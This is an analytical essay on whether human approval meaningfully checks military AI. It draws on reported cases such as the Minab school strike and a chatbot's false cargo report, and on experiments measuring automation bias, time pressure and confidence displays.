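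Those officials told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to EconoTimes' account of the investigation, Maven then included the site among its recommended targets. Military Times reported that CNN's sources also blamed outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The mistake was years old. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives further details from the reporting, though it comes from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration and its headline puts more of the blame on AI than its text does. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base. A 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was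 not connected to the main intelligence database.

A person probably approved the strike. Pentagon officials say that commanders make such decisions, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, though he had no published findings to rely on. Whether a person approved the strike matters less than what that person could have checked. A recent satellite image would have raised serious doubts about the target, and the analyst's note from 2019 might have settled the matter if anyone preparing the strike could have found it.

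But reviewers had little time to check each target. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Planners may have reviewed many of these targets earlier, and different teams would have worked in parallel. Even so, officials said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school. One person spending half an hour on each target could have checked only 24 in a 12-hour shift.

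According to Erfan, some staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir considered the staff's job.

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame humans rather than AI for the strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on Maven, said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he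 could barely find people to fill the posts.

The role of language models is even less clear. Summers says Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the war, and two sources confirmed to CBS News that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how they used it. These accounts don't establish whether a language model ever handled the school's record.

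The Minab strike could have happened without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military's databases still showed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer questioned the target, but the attack went ahead. At Minab, too, the record was wrong before any model used it. Maven probably contributed by letting a small staff prepare a very large number of strikes quickly, which reduced the chance that somebody would check this one again.

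### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

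These changes address the apparent fault directly, since signs of a playground in an image would conflict with a record of a military compound. But Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone has to change the record or the next person who consults it will find the same mistake. It also can't remove a target, so its warning helps only if an analyst acts on it.

The effect of software that flags civilian sites will depend on whether analysts keep checking the other targets themselves. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets include ten civilian sites. Analysts working alone would find six of them, and the software would find eight. If the analysts check every target as carefully as before, and their misses are unrelated to the software's, on average less than one site will remain undetected. If they check only the targets the software flags, two will remain, which is still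 fewer than the four they would have missed alone. The software would do harm if it found fewer than six and the analysts checked only the targets it flagged.

The misses probably won't be independent, because analysts and software may both depend on the same old image, or a headquarters may use similar models to propose targets and to check them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call a related problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared AI designs reduce the variety of thinking that helps people notice surprise and deception. A separate source of information, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town, may therefore be a better check than a second model using the same files.

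None of the changes to Maven limits the number of targets per day. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticises the lack of a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would come too late for the first victims, but it could stop a faulty process from harming more people. A person who sees one target at a time is unlikely to do that.

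### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began preparing to intercept it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely, according to a summary by Schuler (2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

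An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much damage as the first, because officers are used to reports in that format and tend to assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Writing the report by hand might also have forced the analyst to notice which claims had no good source.

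The story depends on four unnamed people, one of whom called the report "entirely false". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The model's error is therefore reported in some detail but not officially confirmed, and outsiders can't tell what in the data caused it.

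Several people were in the loop, with very different chances of catching the mistake. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. Readers of the finished report would first have had to learn that a chatbot had identified the cargo. CNN also found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI, so readers could not assume that anyone had made the comparison.

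A careless analyst could have misread the manifest without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers". Such officers don't explain how uncertain their information is, or even ask where it came from. In Schneider's view, AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the underlying data. A chatbot can also immediately supply plausible reasons for a conclusion, which an unaided analyst would have to invent.

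The officials who looked again stopped the operation, which counts against the view that human review is worthless. Keating points out that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the error was discovered. If a routine check exposed it, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if one official happened to become suspicious, the next false report may get through.

### What the defenders reply

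Defenders of human approval can point out that people made terrible mistakes before AI, such as the Belgrade bombing and the incident in Afghanistan in which soldiers under the platoon leader Ramos fired on their own comrades. A fair test would compare the rate of mistakes with and without the software, for similar targets and the same amount of time. No such figures are public for Maven or Lavender. Without them, a few cases can show how approval fails but not whether AI has made failure more common.

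This reply is a stronger defence of AI than of human approval. Fewer mistakes would be a reason to use the software but, like the DASH-3 scores, would not show that the officer who approves its output adds anything. A lower error rate can also produce more deaths if the number of strikes rises fast enough.

The other reply is that removing the person removes the last check. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computerised warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Petrov could draw on knowledge that did not come from the computer. He expected a real first strike to be massive, but the system showed only a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He also had the authority to act on his doubts. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship likewise went back to the intelligence behind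 the report. Someone who sees only a name on a screen and has 20 seconds to decide has no comparable way to disagree with the machine.

Few sceptics want to remove the person. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and help users regain their understanding of what the system is doing. They also want employers to preserve overseers' skills and rotate them before they tire. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write down the reasoning behind their decisions so that others can audit it. Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, with governments agreeing in advance which judgements must remain human. These measures all take time or people, so they would reduce the gain that made the software attractive.

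On the public evidence, final human approval is worth keeping, but it is a poor reason to accept more targets or less time for each. An armed force that wants to rely on it should be able to say what information the approving officer has that the software lacks, and how often officers reject a recommendation. A very low rejection rate would be a reason to investigate whether officers had stopped examining the recommendations, though it could also mean that the software is very good.

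### Where the four views part

If machines are to propose and officers are to choose, the officers need to recognise, in the minutes available, when a model is likely to be wrong. Sceptics expect them to fail at this more often as the software improves and the pace of operations rises, so the first question is whether they can do it.

If they can't do it unaided, on-screen explanations might help, as van Diggelen and colleagues hope. But a fluent explanation could also make a mistake more convincing, as the tidy format of the report about the Chinese ship did. The second question is therefore whether confidence displays and explanations improve people's decisions.

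Steering also depends on whether operators' corrections improve the model. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects later training. If a tired officer approves a bad plan and engineers treat the approval as a sign of quality, the model may learn to produce similar plans.

The fourth question is whether an armed force can test human supervision before it fields a system, and keep testing it afterwards. Those who want control built into the whole system need such tests to know whether their limits, handovers and training work. The sceptics need them too, to check whether an officer who catches planted errors in the first week of using a reliable system misses more of them after several months, as their argument implies.

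## Can operators judge a model's reliability under time pressure?

People over-rely on a model when they follow its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, uses the term "appropriate reliance" for telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

Operators can cause deaths by relying too little on a system as well as too much, although debate about military AI concentrates on over-reliance. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

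### What an agreement rate hides

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the model. Suppose a model makes 60 recommendations, 54 right and 6 wrong, and two officers review them all.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 54 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 90% |
| Officer B | 48 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 90% |

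Officer A judged every recommendation correctly. Officer B accepted every wrong recommendation and rejected six good ones, yet has the same agreement rate. An officer who approved all 60 without reading them would have done better than B. A useful study therefore needs to measure both how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

An operator who makes the same mistake as a model might have made it without the model's advice. To measure whether advice influences people, many experiments therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, then ask for a final answer. If the answer is yes or no, researchers count how often people switch. If it is a number, they calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. An analyst who first estimates 40 vehicles, sees the model's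 estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The drawback of this method is that operators in a headquarters often see the recommendation before they have formed their own opinion.

### Trust as a stand-in for reliance

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) complain that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI. A study that measures trust this way cannot identify an officer who follows a model without trusting it.

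In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four simulated tasks at once: monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a prompt appeared after their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

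Neither the trust the aviators reported before the trials nor the trust they reported after each one predicted how long they used the automation. They used the 70% and 90% versions about equally. But they were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Automation improved their scores but did not reduce the workload they reported, perhaps because they kept watching it.

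With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. It also recorded how long the automation was on, not whether the aviators stepped in when it made mistakes. Even so, a headquarters that asks its staff how much they trust a model should not assume that the answers predict what they will do when they are busiest.

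Benk and Sokol also point out that nobody can calibrate trust without knowing which advice was right. Analysts can often find out later whether a vehicle was a tank, but rarely whether a division should have crossed the river upstream, because the division crossed only once. In Benk and Sokol's own example, an AI system correctly tells a hiker caught in fog which path is shorter, although length is not what matters most. The hiker takes that path, which has no shelter, and slips and is hurt when a storm breaks.

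Benk and Sokol prefer to evaluate how people structure a decision rather than its outcome, though they concede that this is difficult. Most experiments on reliance avoid this difficulty by using tasks with a known answer. Their results therefore apply more readily to identifying aircraft than to choosing a course of action.

### Sixty recommendations in an hour

Suppose an officer receives 60 recommendations in an hour, and 6 of them are wrong. A proper check takes three minutes, so the officer can check 20 and has to accept the other 40 unchecked. Each check has an 80% chance of catching an error, and the officer never rejects a correct recommendation.

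If the officer picks the 20 at random, they will contain two of the six errors on average. The officer will catch 1.6 of these, and 4.4 errors will get through.

Now suppose that 20 of the recommendations concern a foggy area, where the model does badly, and that these contain five of the six errors. An officer who knows about this weakness checks those 20 and catches four errors on average, so two of the six remain.

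Raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% through more careful checking would prevent 0.4 errors, compared with 2.4 from knowing where to look. An officer who picked the 20 at random and caught every error among them would still miss four others.

Knowing the model's average reliability doesn't help much either. The model is right 90% of the time overall, but 75% of the time in the fog and 97.5% elsewhere. An officer who assumes every recommendation is 90% likely to be right will trust the model too much in the fog and too little elsewhere, and will have no basis for deciding which recommendations to check first.

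The officer could also spend 90 seconds on each check and cover 40 recommendations. If the officer picks recommendations at random, this is worthwhile as long as the quicker checks catch more than 40% of the errors they cover. An officer who starts with the foggy area gains less from covering more recommendations, so the quicker checks would have to catch about 73%. Rushing is therefore reasonable if the officer does not know where the errors are, but usually a poor choice otherwise.

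Officers might gain this knowledge from experience, from training or from a display that flags doubtful cases. They can use the knowledge only if they still have time to decide which recommendations to check.

### Two and a half seconds

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that leave no time for a separate check. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work, and one of its staff was a co-author. Seventeen participants, with an average age of 24, wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone over dark terrain. A marker appeared over each object as it came into view, and an AI assistant coloured the marker red for a target or blue for a non-target. The participants had 2.5 seconds to press one of two buttons. They knew the assistant could be wrong.

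A fast version of the assistant gave its cue immediately and was right 78% of the time, while a slow version took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the cue was right, participants scored 87.1% with the fast assistant and 90.3% with the slow one, compared with 50.2% and 61.1% when it was wrong.

Baker and colleagues call the response to the fast assistant "blind compliance", which is too strong because participants overruled about half of the wrong cues. Anyone who obeyed all of them would have scored 0%. The paper also gives no score for people working without cues, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes participants would have made anyway.

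The assistants differed in both speed and accuracy, so it is hard to say why people resisted the slow one's errors more often. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own impression first. Some may also have pressed the button before the cue arrived. The slow assistant's greater accuracy is a less likely explanation, because a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids. But only an experiment that varied speed and accuracy separately could distinguish their effects.

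The results also give little support for human review at this speed. If each assistant made errors as often as programmed, participants were right about 79% of the time overall with the fast assistant, barely better than the 78% it would have scored alone. With the slow assistant, they were right about 87% of the time, slightly worse than the 90% it would have scored alone.

Baker and colleagues then combined the participants' answers by computer to simulate teams. When the cues were wrong, simulated teams of eight scored about 74% with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. Adding information from the participants' brain activity raised the score with the fast assistant to about 82%. But the participants did not work in teams, where colleagues talk to one another and one confident person can lead the rest into the same mistake.

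The study's 11.7 million simulated team decisions are also weaker evidence than that many independent decisions would be, because they reuse the answers of the same 17 people. Each participant saw about 150 objects with the slow assistant, and the assistant would have been wrong about roughly 15 of them, so the score of 100% depends on very few errors. The paper also describes the workload inconsistently, as high throughout in one place and as alternating between low and high in another.

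### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They had ten or seven seconds for each image, and the harder images hid one of these features completely. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

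Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because a person who switches answers after AI advice may be correcting a mistake rather than over-relying on the AI. Few of the 9,000 participants had much technical knowledge (only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly). They also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on the practice images, when guessing would have given them 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Consistent with this, people who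 got every practice image right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The estimates for trials with wrong advice only are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

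Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but the number of trials casts doubt on this. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, about 520 of them with AI advice. The researchers say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was correct or incorrect at random, that should have left about 260 trials, but the analysis contains 516.

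It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, it counts a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer as having rejected right advice. The number of trials for the public suggests the same problem. The figures for wrong advice would then also understate how often people abandoned a right answer when the AI contradicted it, particularly for the public, who probably started with more wrong answers.

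The difference between the groups is still fairly good evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but it doesn't show that military training was the reason. The cadets also knew more about AI, took the survey three years later and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI, but they accept that they cannot prove what caused it. Cadets may differ from other students in many ways that the survey did not measure.

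The researchers' description of the adviser also influenced the cadets more than the public. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way, while the public's rates were almost the same in both cases. Caution about an untested model would be sensible in a headquarters, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The cadets' caution therefore doesn't show that they could recognise bad advice.

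The comparison also supports Benk and Sokol's case for distinguishing trust from reliance. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

### What haste changes

The aircraft studies do not isolate the effect of time, because the images also became harder to read. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the time pressure and kept the task the same. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

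In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, though they could continue after it reached zero. Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice before answering, and others answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. A best answer earned 1 point and an acceptable one 0.5. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that participants matched.

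| | Score without clock | Score with clock | Seconds per puzzle without clock | Seconds per puzzle with clock | Over-reliance without clock | Over-reliance with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When advice came first, time pressure made people much more likely to accept poor recommendations. Yet their average score hardly fell, while the score of people without AI fell sharply, so the AI was more valuable under time pressure. A commander who looked only at over-reliance might withdraw a tool that was helping, but the average score alone might not show that the staff had stopped catching its mistakes.

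Under time pressure, participants who saw the advice first could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 for those who answered before seeing it. Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. A bad prescription lost an alien doctor at most one point, but seven more correct answers can't make up for a strike on the wrong building.

Some people were consistently better at using the AI. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into halves by how much they over-relied on it. The half that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half did not reliably beat the AI. Behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the second ten, but personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. A headquarters might therefore gain something by testing people on the task to decide who should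 check the AI.

A smaller experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. When advice came first, time pressure did not significantly increase over-reliance, apparently because people who had worked under pressure kept their quicker habits after it was removed. If military staffs behave the same way, they may not return to careful checking when a busy period ends.

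### Why the results conflict

Other experiments also found that time pressure increases reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, it raised the average weight that 28 participants gave to AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54. This is a small change, since a person whose own estimate was 20 points from the advice would move 10.8 points towards it instead of 9.6. In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

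Relying more on an automated aid can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. When they had to hurry, they followed its recommendations more often and did at least as well as the aid alone.

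But time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less. Giving them less time for their first answer had no consistent effect.

Part of the explanation may be that people in a hurry choose whatever requires least further work, which means accepting advice that is already on the screen or keeping an answer they have already given. This fits the result from Cao and others, and the large increase in over-reliance when Swaroop and colleagues showed the advice first. It doesn't explain why participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave more weight to the advice under pressure, since calculating that weight requires a first estimate, which they could have kept.

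If the explanation is broadly right, what a system does by default matters a great deal. The same overloaded officer could appear to rely too little on a system that waits for approval and too much on one that acts unless somebody stops it.

The aid's reliability matters too. If a hurried person is right 80% of the time, following a model more often will usually improve the results when the model is right 95% of the time and worsen them when it is right 60% of the time. Loft (2023) found in *Automated decision aids* that people doing a simulated air traffic task were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

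Relying on a model more or less is also not the same as judging it better. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked people to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants who had 12 seconds used the advice less accurately than those who had 25 and reported a higher workload. In simulated luggage screening with 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray, time pressure also made results worse when people saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image, but not when they saw it afterwards. In both cases, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

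Time pressure doesn't always affect reliance in the same way, but there is fairly consistent evidence that it doesn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong. It helped mostly when the aid was good and people would have done better to follow it even without the pressure.

### From volunteers to military staffs

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel, because fairly junior staff identify aircraft and experts often decide no better than other people. The later West Point results weaken that argument, since cadets behaved differently from civilians of similar age. But the cadets also differed from a military staff, as they were about 23 years old, were not yet officers, and received 0.1% of the points in a course for taking part. Ranes and colleagues tested aviators with the relevant seniority, but the aviators managed a simulated cockpit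 rather than checking intelligence or plans.

The limits of human attention probably apply to military staffs as well, since even an experienced analyst can't inspect an image thoroughly in two seconds. The effects are much less likely to be the same size. Analysts know their subject, which should help them notice an implausible recommendation, but they may also be tired, afraid of delaying an operation or reluctant to contradict a superior, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce any of this.

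The models in these experiments were also unusually poor. The advice about aircraft was wrong half the time, and Baker and colleagues' fast assistant was wrong 22% of the time. A headquarters would be very unlikely to use such systems. If staff check a better model less carefully, as sceptics of human approval expect, the experiments could underestimate over-reliance in the field. However, staff who use one model for months could learn its weaknesses, which no participant could do in 20 minutes.

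An even more serious gap is that the model's errors in the aircraft and alien experiments occurred at random. Participants could find an error by examining a case, but could not learn that the model was weak in certain conditions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an officer with 60 recommendations would check those from the foggy area first, which made the largest difference in the worked example.

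### An experiment that would answer the question

A better test would use serving analysts and planners, their normal software and realistic cases with known answers. It would vary the time available and the model's reliability separately, which Baker and colleagues did not do. For one group of participants, the model's errors would cluster in a recognisable condition such as fog or old imagery. For the other, they would occur at random. If the first group caught more errors than the second, they would be using knowledge of the model and not just checking hard.

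The researchers would also need scores for the model alone and for officers without it. They would have to record which recommendations the officers opened, and in what order. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey used a simple method for this in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Participants uncovered parts of an X-ray with a mouse, which showed how much of it they had inspected before deciding.

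Testing whether time pressure makes officers follow more of a model's wrong recommendations would take many hours of their time, because good models make few errors. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share they follow, researchers would need about 95 wrong recommendations with time pressure and 95 without, by the usual statistical standards. They would need more if each officer tends to repeat the same mistakes. If an officer reviews 60 recommendations an hour, a model that is wrong 10% of the time produces 95 errors in about 16 hours. A model that is wrong 3% of the time takes about 53 hours, and one that is wrong once in 1,000 cases takes almost 1,600.

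The most useful result would be how short a check can get before officers stop looking in the right places. If they still checked the foggy area first when given three minutes per check, but chose where to look almost at random when given 30 seconds, commanders would know roughly how much time an approval needs. If they chose at random even with three minutes, more time alone would not solve the problem, and they would need better training or a display that showed them where to look.

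## Do confidence displays and explanations help operators?

Software might help an officer who can't tell unaided which 20 of 60 recommendations to check. It can show how confident the model is, explain the model's reasoning, withhold the model's advice until the officer has formed an opinion, or warn the officer to look again. Training can also prepare the officer for the model's mistakes. All of these take time, either during the decision or before it.

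### What a confidence figure has to do

Take the 60 recommendations again, with five of the six errors among the 20 from the foggy area. A display could show the model's confidence in several ways:

| Display | Figure in the fog | Figure elsewhere | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure for everything | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Accurate for each area | 75% | 97.5% | 0 points |
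| Overconfident | 95% | 99% | about 8 points |

Engineers calculate the calibration error by grouping the recommendations by the figure shown, comparing that figure with the share that were right, and averaging the differences across all recommendations. By this measure, showing 90% for everything is perfect, but it gives the officer no reason to check one recommendation before another. The overconfident display is badly calibrated but still ranks the foggy cases lowest, so the officer would know to check those first. However, an officer who sees 95% may decide that no check is needed. A useful figure therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones and be roughly accurate.

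Engineers have many methods for correcting calibration, but few researchers have asked whether people act differently afterwards. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated each application, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. Everyone learned the real outcome after each case. Correcting the model cut its average calibration error from about 9 points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans.

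The correction made no clear difference to how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. That is unsurprising after 20 cases. If a model shows 80% confidence but is right 71% of the time, about 14 of 20 forecasts will be correct instead of 16, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. Staff who used one model for months might notice the difference.

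Distorting the figures had more effect. According to prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the formula Nizri and colleagues used, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and a displayed 10% like about 17%. They exaggerated the calibrated figures to cancel this out, and people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely in both experiments.

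But following a model closely does not necessarily lead to good decisions. The exaggerated display deliberately overstates confidence, so only about 79% of the recommendations it marks as 90% would be right. That may help people who would otherwise rely on the model too little, but an officer who uses the figures to decide what to check would check too few cases.

### When a confidence label should change the decision

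Operators can understand and use a confidence label without making better decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students had up to 25 seconds per mission to accept an aid's choice between two uncrewed vehicles or pick the other one. The aid was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether it was "highly confident" (a 90% chance of being right) or "somewhat confident" (60%).

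The labels brought no overall benefit. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. They also took longer and reported a higher workload.

Suppose 100 recommendations are split equally between the two labels. Accepting all of them gives 75 right decisions, while rejecting every "somewhat confident" one gives 65, because that advice is still right more often than not. The label can therefore help only if it leads operators to check the advice better. Students spent extra time on missions with that label, but this did not improve their checks.

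An older experiment had a better result. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

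In that experiment, however, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. With two options to choose between and equal numbers of high- and low-confidence recommendations, accepting all the advice would give the right decision 57% of the time, and rejecting only the low-confidence advice would give it 82% of the time. Some pilots rejected low-confidence advice outright, even when it was right. This was a good rule for that aid, but few armed forces would field a planning model whose low-confidence advice was wrong three times out of four.

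The 2024 paper suggests another reason why results differ. Graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, have helped people who were also doing a second task. These people may depend more on a label because they have less time to check for themselves. Most headquarters staff also handle more than one task at a time, so a single-task experiment may underestimate how much labels can help them.

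### Uncertainty inside a written answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much safer than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing this:

- For the whole answer, the model supplied one percentage along with its response.
- For each step, it divided the answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own percentage. The screen showed them as a network.
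- For each word, the software used the probability that the model had assigned to the word as it wrote, and shaded improbable words red.

The word-level figure measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. It can be low just because two synonyms were about equally likely, yet high for a false number.

In the experiment, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions. For each question, they read a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and could follow the answer's links or search the web before deciding. The model was wrong on half the questions.

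| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably changed people's accuracy or the time they took. Shading the words made people agree with the model more, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, shading would raise people's accuracy from 79% to 84%, although they would still accept more of the model's errors than they would without shading.

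People who saw the step-by-step display searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. But they aimed their searches better, searching on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Officers should use a display this way, but it did not produce more correct answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this is because language models' confidence figures are often too high and the questions were very hard. One participant checked carefully and felt very confident but still got half the questions wrong. Each display also used its own method and layout, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

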